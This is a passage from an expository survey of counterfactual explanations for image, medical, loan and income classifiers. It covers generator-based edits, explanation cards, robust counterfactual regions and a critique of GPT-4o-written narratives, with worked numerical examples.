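For teaching, the safest wording doesn't mention the classifier: "Scarlet tanagers have black wings, and this bird's wings look red." This keeps everything useful to a learner and includes only claims the system has checked, though imperfectly. It would not help a developer who wants to know why the classifier makes mistakes. Yamauchi and colleagues describe a photograph of a jay that a classifier labelled a little blue heron. The phrase with the highest influence was "wetland habitat", and most of the training pictures of little blue herons show wetlands. A sentence about the jay's plumage could have taught a student a real difference between the two birds but left a developer believing that the classifier relied on plumage.

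## Edited images: naming the change that altered the classifier's answer

Hendricks and colleagues wrote their sentences about birds without running the classifier on edited pictures, because convincing edits were hard to make. Generative models have since made such edits much easier. These models learn from many pictures to turn a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a new picture of the same kind. A researcher can change the vector for a picture of a face to add a beard, then run the classifier on both pictures. If the classifier's answer changes and the beard is the only difference between the pictures, the test supports a sentence saying that the beard changed the answer.

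The search used for the loan applicant would also run on pixels, but it tends to find changes that no sentence can describe. Tiny adjustments spread over a whole picture can alter a classifier's answer although a person sees no difference. Researchers call the result an adversarial example. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Counterfactuals for Neural Networks via Attribute-Informed Perturbation*, define a counterfactual image in a way meant to exclude these:

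x* = argmin l(x, x₀), subject to f(x*) = 1 and P(x*) > η

Here x₀ is the original picture, l is a distance, and 1 is the desired class. P(x*) is how likely the new picture x* is among real ones, and it must exceed a threshold η. The change must also be visible to people. A generative model helps meet the likelihood condition because it mostly produces pictures that resemble its training data.

### Moving through a generator's latent space

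Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, used this approach on a classifier that labels faces as attractive or not. They chose six attributes to test: blond hair, heavy makeup, baldness, a moustache, youth and maleness. The faces came from StyleGAN2, an existing generator that they left unchanged. They trained a small network, the shift predictor, which takes a face's latent vector z and a request such as "add a moustache" and returns a new vector ẑ. During training, the generator turned ẑ into a face, and a separate classifier checked whether the face had the requested attributes. The training reduced this loss:

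L = L_a + γ‖ẑ − z‖

L_a is large when the new face doesn't match the request. The other term, weighted by γ, penalizes moving far from the original. Nobody had to label the generated faces by hand.

The edited faces then provide two scores for each attribute. Write a for "has the attribute" and â for "lacks it", y for the answer "attractive" and ŷ for "not attractive":

NEC = P(ŷ after setting A to â | a, y)

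SUF = P(y after setting A to a | â, ŷ)

Necessity (NEC) is the share of faces with both the attribute and the favourable answer that lose the answer when an edit removes the attribute. Sufficiency (SUF) is the share of faces with neither that gain the answer when an edit adds the attribute. For example, if 50 faces with heavy makeup get "attractive" and removing the makeup changes the answer for 20 of them, the necessity of makeup is 0.4. If 80 faces have neither makeup nor the favourable answer, and adding makeup changes the answer for 48 of them, its sufficiency is 0.6. Alipour and colleagues compute both scores for increasing and for decreasing each attribute.

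On 200 generated faces, increasing makeup and youth was most likely to change the classifier's answer from "not attractive" to "attractive", and increasing baldness or a moustache was most likely to do the reverse. These results describe the group, and with a necessity of 0.4, the answer stays the same for three in five faces. A sentence about one person should therefore be based on the result for that person's own face.

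The scores also agreed with a logistic regression whose rule the researchers knew, and which predicts attractiveness from the attribute values alone. This is good evidence for the scores but weaker evidence for the edits, because the regression never receives the picture and so cannot react to changes in skin or lighting that could affect an ordinary image classifier.

Alipour and colleagues report that edits change other attributes along with the intended one. The training checks only the attributes named in the request, so only the distance penalty discourages an edit that adds baldness from also removing makeup. They first present these extra changes as a sign of realism, but their conclusion lists the failure to separate attributes as a drawback. It is clearly a drawback when the explanation names a single attribute. If the edit made a face both bald and older, the test supports "bald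 and older" but doesn't show whether baldness alone would have changed the classifier's answer.

### Why a generator changes more than it should

Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, ask how a classifier's answer would have changed if a woman's face had had a beard, and explain why image generators handle such requests badly. Many generators are trained with a critic that penalizes unrealistic pictures. Women with moustaches are rare in collections of celebrity photographs, so the generator may fail to add the moustache, or may remove features typical of women to make it fit. If the classifier then answers "man", the moustache may have contributed little to that answer.

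One study used 480,000 computer-made scenes covering every combination of six factors, such as floor colour and object size, so the researchers could look up the picture they needed instead of editing one. For one misclassified scene, floor colour was the only single factor whose change corrected the mistake. But the researchers had set up the data so that floor colour affects brightness, and they let the brightness change too. Changing brightness alone didn't correct the mistake, so floor colour mattered, though perhaps only in combination with the new brightness. Letting brightness change is reasonable when the question is what would happen if the scene were different. To show that the classifier depends on floor colour itself, one has to hold brightness fixed.

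### Finding the change first and naming it afterwards

Alipour and colleagues could test only the attributes on their list, and in medicine people may not know which ones to list. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) describes StylEx, a system that finds influential changes first and leaves people to name them. It trains a generator to rebuild photographs so that the classifier gives each rebuilt picture the same output as the original. This matters when the classes differ in small details. A generator trained on retinal photographs without the classifier produced only pictures in the class "healthy", and none of its edits changed the classifier's answer.

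The generator has thousands of internal settings, called style coordinates, many of which control one visible property. StylEx moves each coordinate up and down, runs the classifier again, and averages the effect over many pictures:

Δ(s, d) = average of C_y(x̃) − C_y(x)

C_y is the classifier's score for class y, and x̃ is the picture x after moving coordinate s in direction d. The system picks the coordinate with the largest average effect, sets aside the pictures that this coordinate explains, and repeats the search on the rest.

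In a test on 1,000 pictures, changing up to ten coordinates altered a perceived-age classifier's answer for 93.9 per cent of faces, but altered a cat-and-dog classifier's answer for only 25.0 per cent of pictures. Reaching 94 per cent for cats and dogs took 40 coordinates, far too many to name in a sentence. For one leaf, three edits with small individual effects together changed the answer. StylEx finds such a set by adding edits until the answer changes. It doesn't then try removing any, so the set may include unnecessary edits.

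The coordinates have no names, so the researchers tested whether people could supply them. They showed users four animations of each edit and asked for the most prominent change in one to four words. Every user wrote "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier, and all users shared a word for all but one of the coordinates. So the edits are easy to recognize. However, the most prominent change may not be the one that affected the score. If an edit added glasses and also made the skin around the eyes look slightly older, users would still write "glasses", even if the older skin had changed the score.

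### What medical experts saw

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, asked experts to name the changes. They applied StylEx to eight tasks on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and photographs of the outer eye. Clinicians described each edit, and a panel that also included engineers and social scientists discussed why it might affect the classifier. Some edits matched textbook signs of disease, such as the spokes that a cataract forms in the lens. The panel suspected that others reflected confounding, in which another variable, such as the patient's sex, was connected to both the visible feature and the diagnosis. The table includes three of these and a fourth edit that the panel attributed to how patients were selected.

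| Edit, as described by the experts | Effect on the prediction | Suspected reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thicker, denser eyeliner | Raised "low haemoglobin" | Both are more common in women |
| Darker chest X-ray | Raised "abnormal" | Sicker patients get portable X-rays at the bedside, which vary more in exposure |
| Lower collarbones | Raised "Black" | Bedside X-rays show collarbones higher, and made up more of the white patients' images |
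| Thicker pale ring around the cornea | Lowered "poor blood sugar control" | The screening programme refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older ones who remain are healthier |

Making the eyeliner thicker in the image raised the classifier's output for low haemoglobin, which is evidence that the model's output depends on eyeliner. Eyeliner and low haemoglobin also go together in the data, probably because both are more common in women, and the same edit raised the network's output for "female". The statement "The model would have been less likely to predict low haemoglobin if you had worn less eyeliner" can therefore be true of the model but useless as medical advice, since wearing eyeliner doesn't change anyone's blood.

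The description of the edit became more precise as more people looked at it. The engineers called it "eye makeup". The panel narrowed this to the thickness and density of black eyeliner, and its social scientists wondered whether other colours or darker skin would give a different result.

However, even experts could misinterpret an edit. Before the medical experts knew which way the corneal ring moved the prediction, they expected it to be associated with worse blood sugar control, since both become more common with age, but it moved the prediction the other way. The paper's description of the X-ray edit is also inconsistent. The abstract calls it underexposure, while the results describe overexposed, darker images, so an engineer who relied on the abstract could correct the wrong fault.

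Lang and colleagues also found edits that the experts could see but not clearly describe. The panel discussed only some of the edits, which one expert in each field had chosen beforehand, partly for how clear they looked. The published examples therefore probably make naming look easier than it is.

### Leaving the naming to language models

More recent systems use vision-language models, which handle both pictures and text. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024; revised February 2026) starts with a large set of counterfactual images. A vision-language model describes how each one differs from its original, and the system combines these descriptions into a general statement about the classifier. Like the StylEx users, the model may pick out a difference other than the one that changed the classifier's answer. Because the descriptions alone are evidence only about the pictures, GIFT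 includes a verification stage that measures how much the proposed explanation affects the classifier's decision.

*DEXTER* (2025) searches for text prompts that make an image generator produce pictures to which the classifier responds strongly. A language model then writes a report on those pictures. The report can reveal a bias that nobody thought to look for. But the pictures may share many features that the classifier ignores, and because *DEXTER* doesn't compare each picture with an edited version, it is hard to tell which features matter.

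Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, choose the words first and let them determine the edit. Their system, DeX, explains why a classifier considers a photograph private. One model describes the photograph and another shortens the description to tags, such as "woman" or "romantic moment". DeX then tests every combination of up to three tags, which makes 175 combinations for a photograph with ten. It doesn't produce a new picture. The classifier takes an embedding x, a list of numbers that represents the photograph, and DeX subtracts a direction for the concept c:

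x̂ = x − e_c

The direction e_c is the embedding of a text that names the concept minus the embedding of a neutral text, scaled to length 1. If the classifier's answer changes, the concept can go into the explanation.

The intended change is known, but the subtraction may remove more than the named concept. In one of Baia and Cavallaro's examples, subtracting "baby" also weakened the match with "one year old". That overlap is harmless, but a link between "woman" and "romantic moment" could lead to a wrong explanation. Since there is no edited picture, a person can't look for side effects.

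### Edits without a generator

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (September 2026) objected to using one opaque model to explain another, because an edited scan may reflect the generator's behavior as well as the classifier's. In their experiments, one generator's edited scans were much more alike than the originals, which suggests that it had learned a standard transformation and applied it to every patient's scan.

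Their own method starts with a scan that the classifier considers healthy and finds the most similar scan that it considers diseased. A program called ReX covers parts of the second scan to find a small set of pixels that is both sufficient and necessary for the "diseased" answer. The method then takes a patch of the healthy scan and moves its pixel values step by step towards the values of those pixels, enlarging the patch if necessary, until the classifier's answer changes. With set limits on how far the edited image could be from the original, this worked for 85 per cent of 560 brain scans and 67 per cent of 277 pictures of skin lesions. With looser limits, the generators succeeded more often on the skin pictures, but changed them much more.

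Kelly and colleagues don't caption their edits, and doing so would be hard. The patch shows where the image changed, but the altered pixels may not correspond to anything a doctor has a word for. Kelly and colleagues argue that an edit used to audit a classifier doesn't have to look like real disease, because auditors want to find harmless alterations that trigger a diagnosis. This is convincing for audits, but the conditions set by Yang and colleagues seem better for a sentence addressed to a patient, who needs a change that is visible and could occur in a real scan.

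### Testing the caption

Suppose a generator's edit raises a classifier's score for "over 40" from 0.30 to 0.70, and the caption reads "beard added". The edit also made the lighting duller. To check whether the caption names the change that altered the answer, one would first have the generator rebuild the photograph without any edit, because rebuilding alone can shift the score. One would then add the beard under the old lighting, and separately dull the lighting without the beard. If the beard alone gives 0.34 and the lighting alone 0.68, the caption is accurate about the picture but wrong about why the answer changed. If neither change alone raises the score above 0.5 but the two together do, the smallest set of changes that flips the answer contains both, and the caption omits the lighting.

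One picture isn't enough for a general claim about beards, and repeating the test with the same generator may produce the same side effects. It would help to use a second editing tool, and to have people check what each edit changed without knowing how the classifier responded. The influence measure of Yamauchi and colleagues doesn't require new pictures, so it could narrow down the candidate captions first. Until someone has tested the changes separately, the longer caption is the accurate one: "The answer changed after an edit that added a beard and dulled the lighting."

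A negative result needs its own check. If adding a beard doesn't change the score, the classifier may ignore beards, or the edit may have been too faint. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) addresses this ambiguity with matched positive controls, which are changes that should produce an effect if the test works. The study also reduces both real and generated pictures to 128 by 128 pixels, so that the classifier can't respond to differences in sharpness. It discloses that the generator had seen all 85 test melanomas during training, so its edits may be better on these than on a new patient's picture.

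## Loan refusals: a fixed sentence with filled-in values

A loan application consists of recorded values, so a program can change any of them exactly, without the side effects of an image generator, and run the model again. It then puts the new values into a sentence template. If it does this correctly, the sentence is true of the one changed application it tried. But applicants rarely reach the listed values exactly while everything else about them stays the same, so they have to guess how the model would treat slightly different values.

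Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations*, built such a system for home equity credit, which lets people borrow against the value of their house. They used 9,870 anonymized applications from real homeowners, with 22 features each. Their refusals give both the old and the new values. For example, someone with an income of $30,000 and a balance of $200 reads that an income of $35,000 and a balance of $400 would have led to approval if all other values had remained constant.

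They also wrote a "positive" version for people who get the loan. It congratulates the borrower, then continues, "If instead you had the following values, your application would have been rejected", and lists entries such as "NetFractionRevolvingBurden: 55". These are the dataset's column names, and few borrowers would know that this one means the percentage of their credit limit that they are using. Mc Grath and colleagues present the list as a safety margin, an answer to the question "How much was I accepted by?" A borrower could use it to judge whether a planned purchase would endanger her next application.

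For these letters, the search targets the boundary between the two answers and stops when the model's output is close enough to it, on either side. In the three-feature loan model from earlier, someone with an income of 50 and savings of 10 scores 7. With the boundary at 6, the search would return an income of 40. But the model approves a score of exactly 6, so "your application would have been rejected" would be false at that income. The letter would have to state an income slightly below 40.

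A borrower could also misread the list as a set of separate limits. In the published example, the three values together lead to rejection, so she may be able to exceed one of them and still get the loan. Staying below all three is certainly safe if a higher burden always lowers the score, but the template does not establish this.

### Steering the search towards certain features

Mc Grath and colleagues were worried about long lists, which are hard to remember. To shorten them, they added a weight θ for each feature to the distance that the search tries to keep small:

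d(x, x′) = Σ θⱼ · |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ

MADⱼ is the median absolute deviation of feature j, as before. A small weight reduces the distance for a change in that feature, so the search is more likely to select it. In the loan model, a weight of 0.5 on savings would halve the distance for the change in savings from 1.25 to 0.625. This is less than the distance of 1 for the change in income, so the letter would name savings instead.

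Mc Grath and colleagues tried two ways of setting the weights. The first uses how well each feature separates accepted from rejected applications across the whole dataset. The second finds the 20 most similar applicants who got the desired answer and uses how their values differ from the applicant's. They hope the second method picks out features that people can change, but it compares different people, so it doesn't show that anyone moved from one set of values to the other.

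The table gives the average number of features in the explanations for 5,000 applications.

| Classifier | No weights | Weights from importance | Weights from similar applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4.86 | 3.95 | 4.71 |
| Neural network | 8.88 | 8.34 | 8.45 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| Support vector machine | 2.50 | 2.01 | 2.44 |

Importance weights shortened the explanations by 11.2 per cent on average, but the choice of classifier affected their length far more. Letters about the neural network would list almost nine features and letters about gradient boosting one or two, although the two models were about equally accurate, at 71 and 74 per cent. Mc Grath and colleagues did not test the letters on people, and they leave open whether shorter explanations are easier to understand.

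Once the program has checked the listed values on the model, the letter's claim that they would have changed the answer is true. The letter does not show why it names these features and not others. That choice depends on the weights, on the scale of each feature, as in the first loan example, and here also on chance, because the search starts from a random point and can end somewhere else on the next run. Barocas and colleagues point out that "approved" also doesn't specify the interest rate. A borrower who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan may still not know how to get a cheap one.

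### What applicants add to the sentence

The template also leaves open how far the statement holds beyond the tested values. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests a balance of $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000 and save the extra $5,000 a year, so she would reach $14,000 at 34. By then her age, income and balance will all have changed, but the bank tested only a change in the balance.

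Günther and colleagues identify three assumptions such an applicant is likely to make and define each mathematically. In these definitions, f(x) is the model's score and t is the score needed for approval. The applicant x₀ scores below t, and the counterfactual x_C scores at least t.

She first assumes that more is also enough, so that a balance of $20,000 would work if $14,000 does. This is monotonicity. Take a set X of approved inputs that includes x_C. The set is monotonically increasing in feature j if

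f(x + λeⱼ) ≥ t for every x in X and every λ ≥ 0,

where adding λeⱼ raises feature j by λ and leaves the rest alone.

She also assumes that the advice survives small changes elsewhere, such as being two years older. The counterfactual is stable if every feature has a lower limit l and an upper limit u around it, with l < x_C < u, such that

f(x) ≥ t for every x with l < x < u.

The limits form a box around the counterfactual, and the model approves everyone inside it.

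Finally, she may assume that people like her would get the same advice. The counterfactual is stable around the input if there is a box around the applicant herself, l < x₀ < u, such that

f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (x_C − x₀)) for every x with l < x < u.

In words, the model now refuses everyone in the box, and the same change would get each of them approved.

The loan model from earlier is monotonic, since a higher income or more savings never lowers the score, but its letter fails both stability conditions. An income of 50 with savings of 5 scores exactly 6, the approval threshold. If the applicant gets the raise but her savings fall to 4.9, she scores 5.98 and the model refuses her. A similar applicant who starts with slightly less would also be refused after the same raise. This problem is common because a search for the nearest approved input tends to stop right at the boundary.

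### A tree for which every assumption fails

Suppose another bank uses a small decision tree, which asks a series of questions about the application. Amounts are again in thousands.

- If income is below 50, refuse.
- If income is at least 50 but below 60, approve people with less than five years in their job and refuse the others.
- If income is 60 or more, approve people with savings of at least 10 and refuse the others.

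The applicant earns 40, has saved 5 and has been in her job for three years. Her letter reads "You would have been approved if your income had been 50", which is true.

| Case | Income | Savings | Years in job | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant now | 40 | 5 | 3 | Refuse |
| The change in the letter | 50 | 5 | 3 | Approve |
| A larger raise | 65 | 5 | 3 | Refuse |
| The right raise, two years later | 50 | 5 | 5 | Refuse |
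| A neighbour on 39 after the same raise | 49 | 5 | 3 | Refuse |

The larger raise shows that the tree isn't monotonic in income. The counterfactual isn't stable, because every box around an income of 50 includes incomes just below 50, at which the tree refuses the loan. The neighbour shows that the counterfactual also isn't stable around the input.

If the bank had named an income of 52, both stability conditions would hold. The box around the counterfactual would cover incomes between 50 and 60, any savings, and less than five years in the job. But if the raise took two years, the applicant would still be refused, because her time in the job would by then put her outside the box. So knowing that a box exists doesn't help her much unless she also knows its limits.

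A program that learns from past data can produce such a tree, though a bank might not design one by hand. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. They note that people often can't control a change precisely, so an applicant can overshoot the target and end up worse off. Random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees, can have even more irregular boundaries. Günther and colleagues plot a forest of 20 trees trained on census data, where going past the counterfactual in the recommended direction brings back the unfavourable answer.

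### Why a single tested point reveals so little

Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible outputs for other, randomly drawn people. They also prove that a refusal letter is not informative in this sense if the applicant knows only that one changed application would succeed. For any finite number of other people, and any outputs assigned to them, some continuous function gives exactly those outputs and also approves the changed application.

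Even if the applicant knows that every higher income would also be approved, that is not enough to predict the model's decisions about other people. The applications that differ from the counterfactual only in having a higher income form a line, and if features vary continuously, the chance that another person's application falls exactly on that line is zero. A box has volume, so other people's applications will sometimes fall inside it, and the applicant then knows that the model would approve them.

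The proof assumes continuous features and a continuous score. Real applications contain whole-number items such as the number of dependants, on which two people can easily match, and a decision tree's output jumps between values. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the tree in Günther and colleagues' example, but the basic point, that one tested application is weak evidence about others, doesn't depend on these assumptions.

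### Putting a region into words

Günther and colleagues propose that the company that provides the explanation should run the extra tests and print the results on an "explanation card". A program can fill in the card from text templates, without a language model.

Their main example is a decision tree trained on the South German Credit dataset, which contains applicants' financial and personal details. An existing program first finds a counterfactual. The researchers then follow it down the tree to its leaf, the endpoint that holds the answer. Each question along the path sets a limit on one feature, and together the limits form the box. In the small tree above, the counterfactual with an income of 52 goes through the questions about income and years in the job, which give the limits already described. The path has no question about savings, so savings can be any amount.

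To find who else could use the same advice, they shift this box back by the suggested change and keep the part that overlaps with the applicant's own refusing leaf. In the small tree, the change is a raise of 12, so incomes between 50 and 60 become incomes between 38 and 48, all of which the tree refuses. The card could therefore state that the same raise would work for people who earn between 38 and 48 and have been in their job for less than five years. It would not work for someone who earns 49, because their new income of 61 would require more savings.

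The South German Credit card first states the refusal, attributes it to a lack of savings, and suggests opening a savings account with 100 DM (Deutsche Marks). It says this remains valid as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account and has savings above 100 DM. It also says that housing and other credits don't influence the prediction, but that changes in other features, such as her job or number of dependents, may alter it. The last paragraph says that similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings, get the same refusal and advice.

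This is much more useful than the bare template, but the wording is inaccurate in places. The advice gives a figure of exactly 100 DM, but the guarantee covers only savings above that. An applicant could also read "as long as you do not open a checking account" as meaning that opening one would lead to a refusal. The box shows only that approval is certain without a checking account, and an applicant who opens one may fall in a different leaf that also leads to approval. In the small tree, for example, someone with an income of 65 and savings of 12 is outside the box but still gets the loan. "The approval is guaranteed if" would be more accurate than "as long as".

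The sentence about housing has the opposite fault. If the box sets no limit on housing, housing makes no difference there, but the tree may still use it for other applicants. The warning about jobs and dependants is accurate but vague, since it leaves out which changes would matter.

A second card shows how the method can help when a model behaves strangely. A tree trained on census data predicts a low income for someone with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week. The card suggests a master's degree and 32 hours. It also states that working more hours is fine, but that the suggestion no longer holds with education beyond a master's degree. A reader of the bare template would reasonably assume that a doctorate would work at least as well.

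The South German Credit card is about four times as long as its refusal and advice alone, which come to 35 words. The whole card also reveals more of the model, and Barocas and colleagues warn that companies may reject fuller explanations for this reason. A card that gives the limits of a leaf discloses part of the tree, and enough customers comparing their cards could reconstruct much of it.

### Regions for larger models

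A box is easy to read off a single tree, but a forest's answer depends on the votes of many trees, whose leaves overlap in a huge number of ways. Even finding one nearest counterfactual is NP-hard for a tree ensemble, according to *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019), so no known method is fast in every case. The survey describes a shortcut that takes each tree that voted for refusal and changes the application to flip its vote. This can fail, because a change that flips one tree to approval may flip another to refusal. Amgoud and Cooper similarly find that their stricter kinds of explanation are generally intractable to compute, except in restricted settings, such as when every feature is a yes-or-no value.

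Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, set the size of the box in advance and look for the nearest place where every point in it is approved. Their program alternates between two searches. The first finds the closest candidate that passes every test so far. The second looks for the worst point in the box around that candidate and adds it to the tests if it is classified as a refusal.

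In the first loan model, with a box that extends 2 either way in income and 1 either way in savings, the first candidate has an income of 50 and savings of 5. Its worst point is an income of 48 and savings of 4, which scores 5.6, below the required 6. The next candidate must still pass with income 2 lower and savings 1 lower, so its income rises to 54. Its worst point is 52 and 4, which scores exactly 6, so the search ends. The letter could offer any income from 52 to 56 with any savings from 4 to 6. This gives the applicant some room, but the centre of the box is 4 further away than the original target, and a larger box would move it further still.

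Maragno and colleagues suggest wording such as an increase in salary "to anywhere between 50,000$ and 54,200$". The upper limit comes from the size of the box that somebody chose, and the model may well approve higher salaries, but a reader might conclude that $60,000 would be too high. A card based on a tree's leaf is better in this respect, because its limits are thresholds that the model itself uses.

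The method works for trees, forests and neural networks, but it varies only numerical features and keeps categories such as housing type fixed. For continuous models, the general guarantee allows the score to fall short of the threshold by a small tolerance, so a careful bank would aim slightly above the threshold.

Other programs save time by not guaranteeing the desired answer throughout the region they return. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, report that two well-known methods return regions in which some points may not get the desired answer. A third method is too slow for reasonably sized forests, and its faster variant has no guarantee. They therefore used *FACET*, a 2023 system for tree ensembles that does provide the guarantee. Without it, a sentence that offers "any income between" two values could be false for some incomes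 in that range.

### What readers do with ranges

Günther and colleagues leave testing their cards on people to future work. There is evidence about a simpler version of the idea, which gives a range for each feature instead of a single value.

VanNostrand and colleagues showed 252 people twelve loan refusals by a random forest that used four features: applicant income, co-applicant income, loan amount and loan term. Half of the participants saw explanations with single values and half saw explanations with ranges, presented as a table, templated text or a drawing. They answered questions about which change would most likely lead to approval, whether the model would approve a new application, and which feature was closest to causing a refusal. Participants who saw ranges answered an average of 9.24 of 12 questions correctly, compared with 5.46 for those who saw single values.

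The written comments partly explain the difference. Of the 125 people who saw single values, 45 assumed that an application close to those values would probably succeed. Nothing in the explanation supported this assumption, which resembles the assumption of stability that Günther and colleagues describe. Of the 127 who saw ranges, 59 described checking whether the values fell inside them.

The design of the test partly determined the result. A single value doesn't show how close a feature is to causing a refusal, so readers who were given single values had to guess the answers to some of the questions. But the test was still reasonable, because applicants face the same questions when they try to act on a letter.

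Ranges did not increase the time participants spent on the questions. Those given text versions took 8.17 minutes, compared with 6.00 for those given drawings, with no significant difference in understanding. An explanation card with many conditions might therefore work better as a picture, at least for sighted applicants.

Ranges did not make the model's behaviour seem sensible, either. Across both groups, 69 people were confused about why the explanations contained particular values, such as why a larger loan would lead to approval. One found the criteria clear but could not see why they were valid. An explanation card would cause the same confusion about the checking account.

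Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, found smaller benefits. They asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from a random forest. Some saw no explanation, and others saw feature attributions, single-value counterfactuals or ranges. The counterfactuals described changes that would lower the predicted price by 50,000. When people could see both the prediction and the explanation, only those shown ranges estimated the true price significantly better than those shown no explanation. In the abstract, the researchers call ranges clearly superior to the other explanations, but the differences between explanation types were not statistically significant.

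In the next part, people predicted the model's output for new houses before seeing any explanation. No group did better than another. This task measures simulatability, and its result matters most to an applicant who wants to learn how a model works. The two studies are compatible because VanNostrand and colleagues let people look at an explanation while they answered. Together they suggest that ranges help people judge a case when they can see the range, but give them little understanding they can apply to other cases.

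Among people who had all the information about the house, those who had seen ranges also chose to rely on the model more often than those who had seen no explanation. Relying on the model was usually a good choice in this experiment, since people made larger errors when they relied on themselves. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, so they could not test whether ranges would also make people rely on a bad model.

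### When one change causes others

An explanation card can list the limits of a box without showing whether an applicant's actions will keep her inside it. In the small tree, she needs an income between 50 and 60 and less than five years in her job. If she waits two years for a promotion, her years in the job rise along with her income, and she is refused.

Karimi and colleagues show that the benefit of changing one feature can be cancelled out by its effects on others. They describe farmers who want a better rice harvest and learn from a model that a higher field would help. Moving the field 100 metres up also makes it about 1°C cooler, so the predicted harvest may not improve. They prove that, in general, changing only the listed features is guaranteed to produce the tested counterfactual only if those features have no effect on any others.

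Their solution is to search over actions instead of changed inputs. For each possible action, the program calculates what else would change as a result, then runs the classifier. This answers the applicant's question much better, but it needs a full causal model of how the features affect one another, with no hidden common causes, and a bank is unlikely to have such a model.

Cards partly solve this problem. The applicant may know that a promotion would take two years, even if the bank doesn't, and she can compare the result with the limits on the card. She can't do this with a short template.

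The bank may also replace the model while she is working on her income. Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, describe applicants who follow the advice exactly and are still refused because the bank has retrained the model. Maragno and colleagues show that a small change to the model can make a counterfactual fail, however large the safe region around it is. Ferrario and Loi propose that banks keep a record of the counterfactuals they have sent and use it when they retrain. Wachter and colleagues had suggested a contract under which the bank honours the advice for a set period. The South German Credit card gives advice for a new application but includes no date until which the bank will honour it.

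## Income predictions: language models that write up the changed features

A program fills the gaps in a loan-refusal template with only feature names and values. A language model can write free text, called a narrative, that combines several counterfactuals, leaves out minor changes and gives advice. It can also add claims that nobody has tested on the classifier, such as a reason why a feature matters. Two published systems use language models in this way on the Adult dataset, which contains census records labelled with whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Both get their counterfactuals from the search program DiCE, and both papers print an example with the records behind it, so readers can compare the text with what actually changed.

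### Five changed records and the rules drawn from them

In *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users*, Fredes and Vitrià (2024) explained the predictions of a random forest. They argue that a single counterfactual is easy to read but shows only one way to change the prediction, while a table of several is difficult for people who don't work with data. Their system therefore gives GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, up to five counterfactuals. GPT-4o first lists rules that seem to explain the change in prediction, then writes a short program that counts how many of the counterfactuals fit each rule. Finally, it writes advice in plain language, giving more weight to rules with higher counts.

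The printed example is a 41-year-old married white man with a school-level education and a blue-collar job. The forest predicts that he earns less than $50,000. The table shows the five changed versions of his record for which the forest predicts a higher income. His age and race are the same in all five, and in one his private employment also changes to self-employment.

| Record | Education | Marital status | Occupation | Gender | Hours per week |
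|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | School | Married | Blue-collar | Male | 30 |
| 1 | Professional school | Married | Blue-collar | Male | 16 |
| 2 | School | Divorced | Professional | Male | 30 |
| 3 | Bachelor's | Married | Blue-collar | Male | 19 |
| 4 | School | Married | Blue-collar | Female | 30 |
| 5 | Doctorate | Married | Blue-collar | Male | 30 |

One of GPT-4o's rules is that being divorced can lead to higher income, even with the same education and the "same occupation". Another is that a professional occupation leads to higher income, even with the same education and marital status. The only divorced man in the table is also the only professional. He is in record 2, where marital status and occupation both changed, so each rule wrongly treats the other attribute as unchanged. Record 2 is evidence only that a divorce and a professional job together changed the forest's answer.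 The job may well have been enough by itself, which Fredes and Vitrià could have checked by running the forest on a married professional.

Record 4 changes the man's gender, but neither the rules nor the final advice mentions gender. Leaving it out of a list of things to do is reasonable, but GPT-4o included marital status in the list, with the comment that changing it is not a practical recommendation. Anyone checking the forest for discrimination would want to know about record 4, since it suggests that the prediction may depend on gender. DiCE lets users block changes to chosen features, but Fredes and Vitrià allowed every feature to vary.

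The remaining rules are also less well supported than they appear. Three records support the rule about education, but in two of them the working week is also shorter, by 14 and 11 hours. GPT-4o inferred from these two records that hours matter less than education, but they don't show this because neither combines the new degree with the old hours. Self-employment appears in only one record, where another feature also changes.

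The counting step cannot catch any of this. GPT-4o's program searches each record for "Divorced" and prints 1, then does the same for "Professional". It doesn't check what else changed or run the forest. The count of 3 for education is correct, but it only measures how often the search returned that change. DiCE tries to return varied counterfactuals and starts from random points, so another run could produce different counts for the same man. Fredes and Vitrià accept that a change found in every counterfactual may not be essential, but they treat frequency as a sign of relevance.

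In the final advice, GPT-4o moves from describing the forest's predictions to making claims about people's actual incomes. It wrote that "data shows" that divorced people have higher incomes with the same education and occupation, but the "data" is one invented record and the forest's prediction for it. It also wrote that working more hours can help, although none of the records increases the man's hours and two reduce them. This claim can only have come from GPT-4o's general knowledge. It may be true of jobs, but nobody tested whether it is true of the forest.

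### Turning the advice back into a record

Fredes and Vitrià evaluated their explanations with a "closed loop". They gave GPT-4o the original record, the final advice and a description of the dataset, but not the counterfactuals, and asked it to write a record that would fall in the higher income class. The explanation passed if the forest predicted the higher income for that record.

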